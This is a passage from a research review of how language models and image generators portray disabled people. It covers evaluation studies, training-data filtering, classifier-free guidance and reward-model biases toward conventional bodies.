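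Some people, however, want hopeful text. Bombieri and colleagues concede that one person might enjoy being portrayed as a model of resilience while another would find it disrespectful. Many disabled people value chatbots as they are. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* cites studies in which an autistic worker called a language model "the only thing I can trust" for help with communication, and other disabled users treated chatbots like a diary. Someone who confides in a chatbot after a terrible day may not want a realistic account of unemployment among disabled people. There are also good reasons for a model not to write despairing or suicidal posts, however common they are on a depression forum.

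This objection is strong when users are choosing the tone of text about their own lives, but much weaker when a model describes disabled people to somebody else. A company that uses simulated customers to plan a product would learn from these posts that disabled people want community and inclusion, but might never learn about doctors' appointments or the cost of equipment. A model could also make its posts more realistic and keep them hopeful, since several of the most distinctive Reddit words, such as "job", "school" and "money", are about ordinary life.

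### Stories and characters

Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, collected disabled readers' reactions to short stories by GPT-4o. They reused a prompt from Gadiraju's study for a story about a disabled person doing their job or completing a task. Each of the 110 readers read one story about a character with the same type of disability as their own. The stories covered seven types of disability.

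In one story, a blind woman called Emily makes coffee and feels "a sense of accomplishment" as the smell fills the room. A third of the readers labelled the sentence ableist, for reasons that included excessive praise and low expectations of Emily's life. In another story, colleagues impressed by an autistic software engineer's ingenuity gather to learn from her. A revision based on readers' suggestions is still complimentary, but it treats her as a colleague rather than someone to marvel at by having her fix a problem and offer to teach the others how to do it themselves.

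Smith and colleagues can't estimate how often GPT-4o writes ableist stories, because they regenerated each story until at least two of three pilot readers with the relevant disability agreed that it contained ableism. Even so, in two of the seven groups, no more than half of the readers found the story as a whole ableist. Agreement about individual sentences was also low, with Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among more than two raters) between 0.18 and 0.40. Disabled readers evidently don't share a single standard for subtle ableism, so any count of it depends on which readers are asked.

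Park and colleagues studied how disabled characters treat others and how others treat them. They had GPT-4o-mini play four students in a simulated college dormitory, with an assignment due at 5 p.m. Each student was autistic in 30 of the 120 simulations, so that the effect of autism wouldn't depend on one character's other traits. After each conversation, the researchers asked the model to answer interview questions as each of the two characters involved.

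Non-autistic characters reported difficulties in 58% of conversations with an autistic partner and 43% of those with a non-autistic one. They said they had treated the autistic character differently because of autism 77% of the time. But the autistic characters rated their treatment at 9.2 out of 10 and, when asked how differently they had been treated, gave an average of only 2.2 out of 10.

The answers changed when the question specified whether the partner was autistic. Autistic characters blamed difficulties on their partner not being autistic in 76% of cases, while non-autistic characters blamed their partner's autism in 35%. Park and colleagues also read a sample of the explanations, which described autistic characters as struggling and needing explicit support, and non-autistic characters as responsible for accommodating them. They conclude that the model assumes autistic people are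 socially dependent, although the percentages alone might suggest that it favored the autistic characters.

They contrast this with the double empathy problem, the idea that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other and that neither side is solely at fault. Non-autistic people also have trouble reading autistic people's expressions and intentions. A story based on this idea might have an autistic student explain the plan clearly and a non-autistic student misunderstand it.

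The interview questions probably encouraged some of the answers. Asking a character whether it treated someone differently because of autism strongly hints at what the interviewer is interested in. The comparison between 58% and 43% is the most convincing result because all the characters answered the same question, which did not mention autism. Even there, everyone in the simulation knew which student was autistic, and the model had little besides that label to distinguish the student from the unlabeled version.

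### Answers to practical questions

Most people use chatbots to get information, and a poor answer can misrepresent disabled people's needs even if it doesn't describe a disabled person. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) includes 234 neutral questions about education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology, and nine versions of each, one per type of disability. For example, "How can parents support children's education at home?" became "How can parents support children with vision impairments in their education at home?"

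They asked 21 models all of these questions and scored the answers in three ways. VADER rated each answer's sentiment, a classifier rated how favourable its social attitude was ("regard"), and another language model rated its quality, including accuracy and completeness. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the answer to the disability question scored at least 5% worse than the answer to the neutral one.

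| Model | Worse quality | Worse sentiment | Worse regard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 22.8 | 55.6 | 55.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29.2 | 59.3 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 58.6 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.3 | 56.4 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o | 48.8 | 51.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 56.8 | 58.0 | 52.1 |

Mentioning a disability had at most a modest effect on tone. If it made no difference and scores simply varied from answer to answer, nearly half of the disability answers would still score lower than their neutral partners. Across all 21 models, the share that scored lower ranged from 50% to 62% for sentiment and from 47% to 61% for regard. The size of the effect cannot be determined without the percentage of answers that scored better. Answers about disability also have to use words such as "impairment", which a word-counting program may treat as negative.

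The quality scores have the same problem, and the disability questions are often harder because they ask for specialised knowledge. A statistical test on Llama 3.1 8B's answers about visual impairment found an average drop in quality much too large to be due to chance. Panda and colleagues conclude that larger models are more accurate, but in their own table the larger Llama 3.1 model did slightly worse than the smaller one, and the Qwen models stopped improving at three billion parameters.

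Panda and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B recommended text-to-speech software, braille and audio descriptions for people with hearing impairments, and wheelchair accommodations for people with visual impairments. The model seems to have treated disability as a single category in which everyone needs the same equipment. It is a small model, and the paper doesn't say how often it made each mistake. But a Deaf user who followed the advice would waste time and possibly money, whatever the tone of the answer.

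### Which disabilities general answers leave out

Dash and colleagues tested whether language models leave out some types of disability when a question doesn't single one out. They asked 17 models 35 questions about accessibility, such as how workplaces can become more welcoming to disabled people, and recorded which of the same nine types of disability each answer covered. GPT-4.1 had the highest average, 64%, or between five and six types. A small Qwen model had the lowest, 44%.

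The models mentioned vision, hearing and mobility most often. Several mentioned vision in more than 90% of their answers, but few mentioned speech impairments in more than 30%. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, mentioned vision in 80% of answers, mobility in 77%, hearing in 69%, neurological conditions in 43% and speech in 29%. Genetic and developmental conditions, mental health conditions, and a category that includes autism and ADHD also appeared less often.

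Dash and colleagues also scored how deeply each answer covered a disability, from 0 (no mention) to 3 (several specific measures). Even for vision and mobility, typically only 20–34% of answers reached the top score. Many answers that count as covering a disability therefore contain little that a reader could act on.

Some omission was unavoidable because the study limited answers to 512 tokens, a little under 400 words. An answer that gave one sentence to each of nine disabilities might also be less useful than one that explained three properly. GPT-4.1 both drafted the questions and judged the answers, which may have raised its own score, although a second model also judged them.

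These limits can explain why answers leave out some disabilities, but not why they so often leave out the same ones. An image generator may omit a speech impairment because there is nothing to draw, but a language model could cover it in one sentence, for example by suggesting that a company let customers type instead of phoning.

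## Training data and the filters that select it

Developers train image generators and language models on more pictures and pages than any team could review, so they use software to assemble the training data. Each program that gathers, scores or discards material could leave out disabled people or keep only one kind of picture of them.

Most public evidence concerns two image collections. LAION-5B, from a non-profit, lists 5.86 billion captioned images, and early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on part of it. CommonPool, the source data for the DataComp research benchmark, has 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. Commercial developers now disclose less. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) note in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that Stability AI describes the training data of Stable Diffusion 3.5 only as "a wide variety of data", some of it synthetic.

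### From a web page to a training set

Imagine that a greengrocer's website has a photograph of a blind woman with a white cane choosing apples.

The builders of both collections started from Common Crawl, an archive of public web pages, and looked for images with alt text, the description that screen readers read aloud to blind people. They used that text as the caption. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt text, and adds that many site owners write it to attract search engines. If the greengrocer left it out, the photograph never enters the collection. A photograph with the alt text "fresh local apples" may enter, but a model will learn nothing from it about the word "blind".

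The builders then score each pair with CLIP and discard those whose image and caption embeddings are too far apart. LAION-5B kept about 12% of some 50 billion pairs, and DataComp's standard filter keeps the top 30%. Newer developers use similar filters, and *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes one example. A pair whose caption mentions a cane could still be discarded if CLIP is bad at recognising canes.

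Other filters remove pictures that seem low-quality or unsafe. *Mage-Flow* (2026), which describes a model built from about 10 billion raw pairs, lists filters for brightness, blur, watermarks, aesthetic appeal and nudity. An aesthetic filter could give a scarred face a low score if the people whose ratings trained it did so, and a nudity detector could reject a picture of a mastectomy scar.

Finally, builders remove duplicates. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) describes removing exact copies, near copies and images with similar content. Deduplication could make pictures of disabled people more varied, because one popular stock photograph of a wheelchair may appear on thousands of sites. But with a loose similarity threshold, builders could mistake photographs of two different wheelchair users for duplicates and remove one.

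A small disadvantage at each step adds up. If pictures of disabled people make up a share *s* of a collection and pass a filter at rate *p*, while other pictures pass at rate *q*, their new share is

$$s' = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-s)\,q}$$

In an invented example, 2% of the images in a dataset show disabled people, and a filter keeps 20% of those images and 30% of the rest. The share showing disabled people then falls to 1.3%. Three such filters in a row would reduce it to 0.6%.

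### How often captions mention canes and braille displays

Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, took objects that blind and low-vision people had filmed on their phones and separated disability objects, such as guide canes and talking book devices, from everyday ones, such as keys. They then searched the captions of LAION-400M, LAION-2B and DataComp-1B for 222 names of disability objects and 312 names of everyday ones. After adjusting for the number of names, they found that captions mentioned disability objects 16–17 times less often than everyday ones. In LAION-2B, names of disability objects made up 0.0026% of the noun phrases extracted from the captions.

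The count shows that models get very few labelled examples of objects such as canes and braille displays. But the ratio doesn't measure bias, because far more people own keys than braille displays, so even an accurate collection would show a gap. The count covers only captions, so it misses canes that appear in pictures but aren't mentioned. It also leaves out wheelchairs and other equipment that blind people don't typically use.

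Massiceti and colleagues also tested how well 25 versions of CLIP recognise the objects. CLIP had to pick the right name out of 20, so guessing would be correct 5% of the time.

| Type of object | Correct, object filmed alone | Correct, object among others |
|---|---|---|
| Used only by blind people | 36.5% | 22.6% |
| All disability objects | 41.8% | 25.8% |
| Everyday objects | 58.9% | 50.9% |

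In one comparison, CLIP was on average 15 percentage points less accurate on pictures taken by blind people than on ordinary web pictures, with a gap of 6.7 to 22.8 points depending on the version of CLIP. Blur, poor lighting and odd camera angles, which are common in blind people's pictures, lowered accuracy. Quality filters check for some of the same faults, so they would probably remove many of the pictures that blind people take of their own lives.

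The problem extended to image generation. DALL·E 2, which used CLIP embeddings in training, drew everyday objects correctly in 74 of 80 pictures but disability objects in only 18 of 80. It drew guide canes as walking sticks. DALL·E 2 is long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current generators.

When developers use CLIP to filter training data, its weakness could also affect the models trained on that data. If CLIP recognises canes poorly, it will probably score a photograph of a cane and its correct caption as a poor match, and the filter will discard the pair. Massiceti and colleagues did not test CLIP as a filter.

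### Which groups CLIP filtering removes

Hong and colleagues tested DataComp's filter on 12.8 million image-caption pairs from CommonPool. They searched captions for words about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and used software to estimate the gender, age and race of people in the images. They also compared languages, countries and types of website. They did not measure disability in either the captions or the images.

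The filter removed captions that mentioned LGBTQ+ identities at higher rates than those that mentioned other groups, and it favoured Western languages and websites. It also removed more images of older women and of younger men. In a sample of 11,000 images with a single face, men outnumbered women by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", because the filter shrinks groups that were already small. They caution that these results don't prove CLIP rejects images because of the group they show, since images of different groups may come from websites with better or worse alt text.

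Thieme and colleagues write that even when pictures of disabled people are available, the filters that select training data often remove data from marginalised groups. They cite earlier research for this and did not measure it themselves, so applying it to disabled people is an inference from what happens to other groups.

The case that CLIP filtering narrows the range of pictures is stronger. Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 percentage points above the next highest. Among the generated pictures in INCLUDE-BENCH, the two clusters of wheelchair users had the highest CLIPScores. If real photographs follow the same pattern, the filter would keep posed, instantly recognisable pictures of wheelchair users and discard more pictures of other disabled people.

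Training images may also be filtered for aesthetic quality. Taylor and colleagues audited the program that selected images for the LAION-Aesthetics collection. The program learned mainly from the ratings of English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. Images whose captions mentioned women were more likely than average to reach the collection's top tier, while those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. Of about 625,000 captions in that tier, nine contained the word "transgender" and none contained "non-binary".

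More recent developers use different methods to judge beauty. *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) describes a filter that compares each image with phrases such as "a beautiful high quality photograph", though with a very low pass mark. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes a scoring model trained on choices that people and other models made between pairs of pictures. Either method could introduce a preference for conventional faces and bodies, but this has yet to be tested for disability.

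### Blocklists and filters for text

The best-documented text filter is the blocklist used to build C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models. C4's builders removed every page that contained a word on a list from the stock photo company Shutterstock. According to Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, the company used the list to filter search suggestions and recommendations, and chose words by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The list includes "sex", so the filter would remove a page of advice about sex after a spinal injury.

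*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that when researchers sorted 100,000 of the pages the blocklist removed by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, health, law and politics. The blocklist also removed 42% of pages in African American English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The researchers checked words for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, but not disability. Some of the removed medical pages were probably about disabled people, but nobody has counted them.

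Filters for text quality remove much more than Shutterstock's list does. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) counted the named people in the web text that each of seven filters removed. Shutterstock's list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. One quality filter, which compares pages with a reference collection, removed 33.1% of the mentions of Western women and 44.6% of those of Western men.

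Stranisci and Hardmeier did not study disabled people, and results for women or gay people can't be used to predict how a filter will affect them, because the direction of the effect changes from one filter to another. A filter that selects for text resembling Wikipedia could plausibly drop informal first-person writing, such as the Reddit posts that Bombieri and colleagues studied.

### Whether models only mirror their data

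A common defence of generative models is that they only mirror their data. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The captioned pictures that people post online show disabled people as society sees them.
2. A training set is a fair sample of what people post.
3. A trained model reproduces the patterns in its training set without strengthening them.
4. So the stereotypes come from society, and developers merely pass them on.

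Captions are a poor guide to how society sees disabled people, because they often don't mention disability. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) shows that people describing pictures leave out whatever seems obvious or irrelevant. Someone is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the people in the photograph. The paper studied words for number, position, time and negation, but someone posting a picnic photograph has just as little reason to mention that a guest is deaf.

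Captions may also omit disability out of courtesy. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (Panda, Yadav and Malviya, 2026) cites a journalism style guide that recommends mentioning disability only when it is relevant. A newspaper that follows this advice will caption a minister in a wheelchair as a minister. Varied pictures of disabled people, like fat people's holiday photographs, may therefore exist online without the labels a model would need to learn from them.

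Stock photographs add to the distortion because photographers stage them to illustrate a theme. A customer who searches for "disability" wants an image that readers will understand at a glance, such as a wheelchair, rather than a man with diabetes at his desk.

A training set is also not a fair sample of what people post. CLIP filtering discards most image-text pairs and can widen an existing gap, as it did between men and women in Hong and colleagues' figures. Developers also decide how much to filter. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes an extra filter for properties such as shape, brightness and watermarks that kept only 43% of 1.18 billion records. The filter made the model worse, especially at drawing text, so the developers dropped it.

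The claim that models reproduce the patterns in their data has the most support. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the apparent gender and race of people throughout that dataset. How often men and women appeared with particular words predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on it. This is strong evidence that data matters, though they had no labels for disability. The result doesn't rule out amplification, because they predicted bias with a fitted line, and a model that doubled every skew in its data would fit a line perfectly. LAION-400M had also already been filtered with CLIP, so its patterns partly reflect that filter.

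Even if the first three claims were true, they would not justify the word "merely", because developers choose the sources, captions and filter thresholds, and can add whatever is missing.

### Scale and better captions

Larger collections may solve only part of the problem. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on 10 billion and 100 billion image-text pairs with the same amount of computing. The larger collection raised accuracy at identifying where household photographs came from, from 35.9% to 41.7%, but had no effect on biased associations between gender and occupation. If the same holds for disability, more data would help models recognise a braille display but would not weaken the link between "disabled" and wheelchairs.

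Massiceti and colleagues' results are less encouraging, even for braille displays. CLIP recognised disability objects better when it was trained on more data, but it also got better at recognising everyday objects, and the gap stayed about the same. LAION-2B has seven times as many noun phrases as LAION-400M but fewer than four times as many distinct ones, so the larger dataset contains much more repetition. Both studies tested models that recognise images, and models that generate them might behave differently.

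Better captions are a more promising remedy. Developers now often have a vision-language model write new ones, as *JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes, and such a model could detect the cane in the greengrocer's photograph. But Kamath and colleagues found that machine-written captions still leave out much of what people leave out. They also found that annotators included specific information when instructed to, and that training on those captions improved the models. Developers could similarly ask for captions that mention visible mobility aids and limb differences, although Kamath and colleagues did not test this.

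When a prompt mentions a disability, a captioning model may add details that the picture doesn't support. Panda and colleagues asked 15 models to describe 200 synthetic pictures, with and without a statement that the person might have a particular type of disability. After a prompt about mental health, a person working at a desk was described as "seemingly withdrawn and tense". The share of descriptions with such unsupported additions ranged from 3% for GPT-4o, which often declined to answer fully, to 94% for the small model Gemma 3 4B. The prompt encouraged speculation, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary captioning. Better instructions and further training substantially reduced the problem.

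Developers have also begun to search for images of rare subjects. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) concludes that developers increasingly need to seek out rare concepts and give them extra weight in training. *Mage-Flow* describes adding pictures of rare concepts, but these pictures go through the same filters as the rest of the data, and the filters could reject them for the same reasons as before.

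When Massiceti and colleagues gave CLIP five pictures of each object, the accuracy gap between disability objects and everyday ones fell from 17 percentage points to 2 for objects filmed alone, and from 25 to 15 for objects filmed among others. This worked best with versions of CLIP pretrained on very large datasets, so scale and careful selection of examples complement each other.

Captioning software can label a white cane in a photo, but it can't identify a disability that doesn't show, such as a man's deafness, and more pictures or a better model won't change that. Only he or someone who knows him can provide that information, and he may not want it in a training set. Some researchers therefore build collections with disability organisations, whose members can decide what to share.

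## Whether training objectives push bodies toward the norm

An image generator could produce skewed pictures even if its training set showed disabled people in the right numbers, with accurate captions, because later steps change how often each kind of picture appears. The claim at issue is that the usual training and sampling methods make typical bodies, or typical signs of disability, more frequent than they are in the training data.

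Typical bodies and typical signs of disability raise different questions. One is whether a generator given the prompt "a runner" shows lean runners with two legs even more often than its training pictures did. The other is whether it adds wheelchairs when the prompt is "a disabled person".

Both questions require a comparison with the training data, and a comparison with the population can mislead. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which Stable Diffusion seemed to exaggerate the gender stereotypes in its data. Much, but not all, of the exaggeration disappeared once the researchers allowed for the difference between detailed training captions and short test prompts. Almost every picture that auditors collected for "a disabled man" shows a wheelchair, but if 95% of the training pictures with such captions already did, training and sampling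 added less than five percentage points. None of the audits of disability measured that share.

### Plain training

Language models, and image generators that build a picture piece by piece, learn by raising the probability of their training data. Say that 2% of the training pictures for some caption show an amputee, and that the model gives such pictures a total probability of *q*. Leaving aside differences within each kind of picture, its average loss is

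$$L(q) = -0.02 \log q - 0.98 \log (1-q)$$

The loss is lowest when *q* is 0.02. A model that never produced amputees would have an infinite loss, so this objective strongly penalizes leaving any group out completely.

The diffusion training objective does not favour the majority either. The error in predicting noise is smallest when the network predicts the average of all the noise that could have produced the noisy picture. A network that did this perfectly at every noise level could generate each kind of picture as often as it appears in the data.

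Real networks are imperfect, however, and mistakes about rare pictures add little to their loss. In the example, halving *q* to 1% raises the loss by 0.004, from 0.098 to 0.102. When capacity or training time is limited, a small improvement in drawing common bodies can lower the average error more than a large improvement in drawing rare ones. A diffusion network that has not learned what a forearm ending below the elbow looks like will predict something close to the average arm, which has a hand.

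It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *Boost-and-Skip* (2025) describes diffusion models as good at learning even rare examples, unlike GANs, an older kind of generator. *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) cites research on systematic biases in diffusion models trained on unbalanced data. Limited capacity may explain misrendered bodies and devices, but it can't easily explain why a generator would draw too many wheelchairs.

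### Guidance

Guidance, the setting for how strongly the prompt steers generation, combines the network's noise predictions for the prompt *c* and for an empty text ∅:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

Here *x*ₜ is the noisy picture and *s* is the guidance scale. At *s* = 1, the prediction for the empty text cancels out and the system uses the network's ordinary prediction for the prompt. At higher values, the system goes past that prediction, further from the one for the empty text.

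Developers use guidance because it makes pictures look better and match their prompts more closely. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a scale of 1.5 reduced a model's FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real pictures, from 9.62 to 2.27. Text-to-image systems often use higher scales. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, list defaults of 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4 for FLUX.2. (Their team, mostly at the Korean university POSTECH, is not the one behind *DisaBench*.)

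The usual reading of guidance is that it changes the frequency of each kind of picture *x* as follows:

$$p_s(x \mid c) \propto p(x \mid c)\; p(c \mid x)^{\,s-1}$$

The first term is how often the model would produce the picture without guidance. The second is the probability that someone who saw the picture would match it to the prompt. Guidance therefore favours pictures that are easy to recognise as examples of what the user asked for.

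#### A worked example

An imaginary town has 1,000 residents, of whom 160 are disabled. Sixteen of the disabled residents use wheelchairs, and nobody else does. A model has learned from one photograph of each resident, and a user asks it for "a disabled person".

Without guidance, 10% of the pictures show a wheelchair. Anyone who sees a wheelchair in this town can be certain that its user is disabled, so *p*(*c*|*x*) is 1. Among the 984 people without wheelchairs, 144 are disabled, so for them it is about 0.146. At *s* = 3 the share of wheelchairs becomes

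$$\frac{0.1 \times 1^2}{0.1 \times 1^2 + 0.9 \times 0.146^2} \approx 0.84$$

The same calculation at other scales gives:

| Guidance scale *s* | Pictures with a wheelchair |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 23% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 3 | 84% |
| 4 | 97% |
| 7.5 | over 99.9% |

At common default settings, nearly every disabled person in this example's output uses a wheelchair, even though the training data is perfectly accurate.

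This resembles Bordalo and colleagues' account of human stereotypes. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) writes the second term of the guidance formula as the ratio *p*(*x*|*c*)/*p*(*x*). Bordalo and colleagues use the same ratio to measure representativeness when the reference group is everyone. On this reading, a guided generator makes the same calculation as a person who stereotypes.

The example leaves out visible signs of disability other than wheelchairs. Suppose eight of the other disabled residents carry white canes. At *s* = 3, about 60% of the pictures would then show wheelchairs, 30% canes and 10% neither. Guidance has nearly removed the people with no visible sign, but the ratio of wheelchairs to canes is still two to one, as in the data. Guidance could therefore explain why generators rarely show invisible disabilities, but not why wheelchairs displace canes and hearing aids,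 unless the captions already tie the word "disabled" more closely to wheelchairs.

#### Why the formula is only approximate

*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) shows that two common sampling methods do not produce the distribution in the formula, and *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves that guidance fails to sample from it. In the simplified cases the second paper analyses, stronger guidance draws more pictures from the outer edge of what fits the prompt. If the network makes any errors, strong enough guidance goes past that edge, which matches the distorted pictures people get at very high settings.

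The 84% is therefore an illustration of the direction of the effect, and a real generator could end up well above or below it.

### Tests of guidance on gender and race

To test the effect of guidance, Kim and colleagues kept the model fixed and generated portraits for 33 occupations at five guidance scales. On FLUX.2, the gap between the highest and lowest share of women in an occupation's portraits averaged 15.9 percentage points. In a test with four racial groups on Stable Diffusion 3, the corresponding gap was 20.2 points.

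Guidance did not always increase the majority's share. On FLUX.2 it increased the male share in 96.2% of the tests with mostly male occupations, but the female share in only 39.6% of those with mostly female ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to produce women when the prompt is empty. The effect changed direction at about 63% women. An occupation whose pictures were 55% female was therefore less female than the model's default, so guidance pushed it toward men.

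Guidance exaggerates whatever sets a prompt apart from the average picture, whether or not most people in the group look that way. Wheelchairs are rare in the average picture and common in pictures captioned "disabled", so guidance should add wheelchairs when the prompt includes that word. Its effect on prompts that don't describe the body is harder to predict. It may also make runners thinner, if a lean runner is easier to recognise as "a runner" than a fat one, but none of these experiments measured body size.

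Roos and colleagues trained small models on data with a known skew, which gave them the baseline that audits of commercial systems lack. In one set of faces, most of the "young" people were women and most of the "old" people were men. The models' pictures were less skewed than the data at low guidance scales and with fewer steps, and more skewed at high scales.

The number of sampling steps also affected how stereotyped the pictures were. When Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for a portrait of a lawyer, the share of pictures that fitted the male stereotype rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased. Women went from about one lawyer in 20 to one in 77, although the model had not changed. A standard quality score stopped improving while the skew was still growing, so the extra steps made the set less varied for little visible benefit.

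These experiments show that sampling settings can amplify a skew. They didn't test disability, so the claim that guidance adds wheelchairs is still an inference from the formula and the results for gender and race.

Guidance is also fairly easy to correct. Kim and colleagues shifted the empty text slightly toward one gender, by an amount that depended on the prompt, so that it differed less from the prompt. On FLUX.2 this cut the range from 15.9 points to 8.4 without a noticeable loss of quality. A similar shift toward wheelchairs might stop guidance from adding them. This would be milder than using the negative prompt "wheelchair", which can remove wheelchairs altogether.

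### Preference training

Preference training balances a higher score from the reward model against a penalty for drifting from the original model. If *r*(*x*) is the reward for picture *x*, and β sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal result maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

where *D*ₖₗ measures how far the new distribution *p*\* has moved from the original *p*. The solution is

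$$p^*(x) \propto p(x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big)$$

Say that a body type appears in 2% of a model's pictures, that its reward is lower than that of other bodies by 1, and that β is 0.5. Its weight shrinks by a factor of *e*⁻², or about 0.135, and its new share is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.135}{0.02 \times 0.135 + 0.98} \approx 0.003$$

The body type's share of pictures falls from 2% to about 0.28%. A reward gap of 0.1 would leave it at 1.6%, so a slight dislike among raters lowers the share only a little unless the penalty is very weak. If raters instead favored that body type by a reward gap of 1, its share would rise to 13%.

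Reward models usually score a picture against its prompt, so the same picture of a one-armed woman can score badly for "a woman" and well for "a woman with one arm". Preference training could therefore make amputees rarer in response to general prompts but easier to generate on request. Whether it does depends on which pictures the raters preferred and what the reward model learned from those choices.

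#### What reward models learn from

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, compare the instructions that raters received for three collections:

- Pick-a-Pic, the source for the reward model PickScore, told people to click the image they personally preferred.
- The Human Preference Dataset, the source for the HPS models, asked raters to rank images by a mixture of aesthetic appeal, match to the prompt and quality.
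- ImageRewardDB, the source for ImageReward, emphasised match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness.

None of these instructions mentions bodies, but a rater who finds a scarred or fat face unappealing can follow the first two faithfully and still give the image a lower score.

Reward models affect much more than the final stage of training. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes developers using them to filter datasets, fine-tune generators, choose the best of several pictures and evaluate results. An evaluator with the same bias toward conventional bodies as the generator would score the loss of other bodies as an improvement.

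#### How reward models score faces

Mannering and colleagues tested whether attractiveness affects judgements of quality by asking 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told the participants that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, participants gave higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, even when asked to judge only fidelity and quality. The effect was stronger when they ranked by aesthetic preference.

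They then edited 100 faces along 40 attributes and checked how each edit affected the scores. The table gives the correlation between the strength of an edit and the score.

| Reward model | "Attractive" | "Chubby" |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | −0.58 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | −0.45 |
| MPS | 0.49 | −0.46 |

Attractiveness was also the strongest correlate for PickScore, at 0.64. ImageReward was the exception, and its preference for attractive faces disappeared when it received a detailed caption for each picture. Mannering and colleagues suggest that its raters' instructions may explain this, but the reward models also differ in other ways.

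As expected, two models that Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned on reward scores produced faces that were more attractive, younger and more often female. In another test, they prompted PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 reward score. Predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, so raising the score had overridden the prompt. This is the closest published parallel to a generator returning a conventional face when asked for an unusual one. However, the method focuses more narrowly on raising the score than ordinary preference training does, and the study did not test scars, facial differences or disabilities.

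Abdel Magid and colleagues found a similar drift in race. They started from noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman for the prompt "A photo of a doctor", and adjusted the noise to raise a reward score. With HPS as the reward, 89.2% of the people who had not looked white at first looked white afterwards, according to image-classification software. With ImageReward, the figure was 76.1%. With CLIP, which wasn't trained on human preferences, it was still 36.2%, so human raters can't be the only cause.

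The reward models also scored men higher for mostly male occupations and women higher for mostly female ones. Abdel Magid and colleagues conclude that the scores partly reward conformity to the dominant group. It is reasonable to predict from this that a doctor in a wheelchair would score lower than a standing doctor for the prompt "a doctor", but they did not test it.

#### Evidence against a preference for certain bodies

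Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, offers a different explanation for some of these patterns. Xu stretched or squeezed the torso in 54 generated pictures, leaving the head and legs alone, and scored the results with four programs. Three gave the original the highest score and marked down both wider and narrower versions, which suggests that they were penalising distortion rather than weight. After Xu controlled for distortion, only PickScore still gave significantly lower scores to wider bodies.

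Xu's measure of body width hardly responded to the stretching, and Xu concludes that this method can't audit body type at all, so the result doesn't show that the other programs are neutral about weight. It is better read as a warning about edited pictures that also applies to Mannering's faces. But a simple penalty for distortion would lower the score for thinner faces as much as for fatter ones, so it would not produce a correlation of −0.58. Mannering and colleagues also found a moderate correlation of 0.35 between attractiveness and HPSv3 scores in two sets of unedited photographs.

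There is very little direct evidence about disabled people. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) compares HPSv2 scores with ratings by representatives of three disability organisations. On a scale where 1 is identical ranking and 0 is no relationship, agreement was 0.14 for a Kenyan organisation of people with vision impairments, 0.02 for a Kenyan organisation of people with dwarfism, and 0.17 for a US organisation of people with dwarfism. HPSv2's scores evidently don't separate good pictures of these groups from bad ones. The comparison did not examine whether HPSv2 scores disabled people below non-disabled people, because every picture was meant to show a disabled person.

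### Anatomy checks and negative prompts

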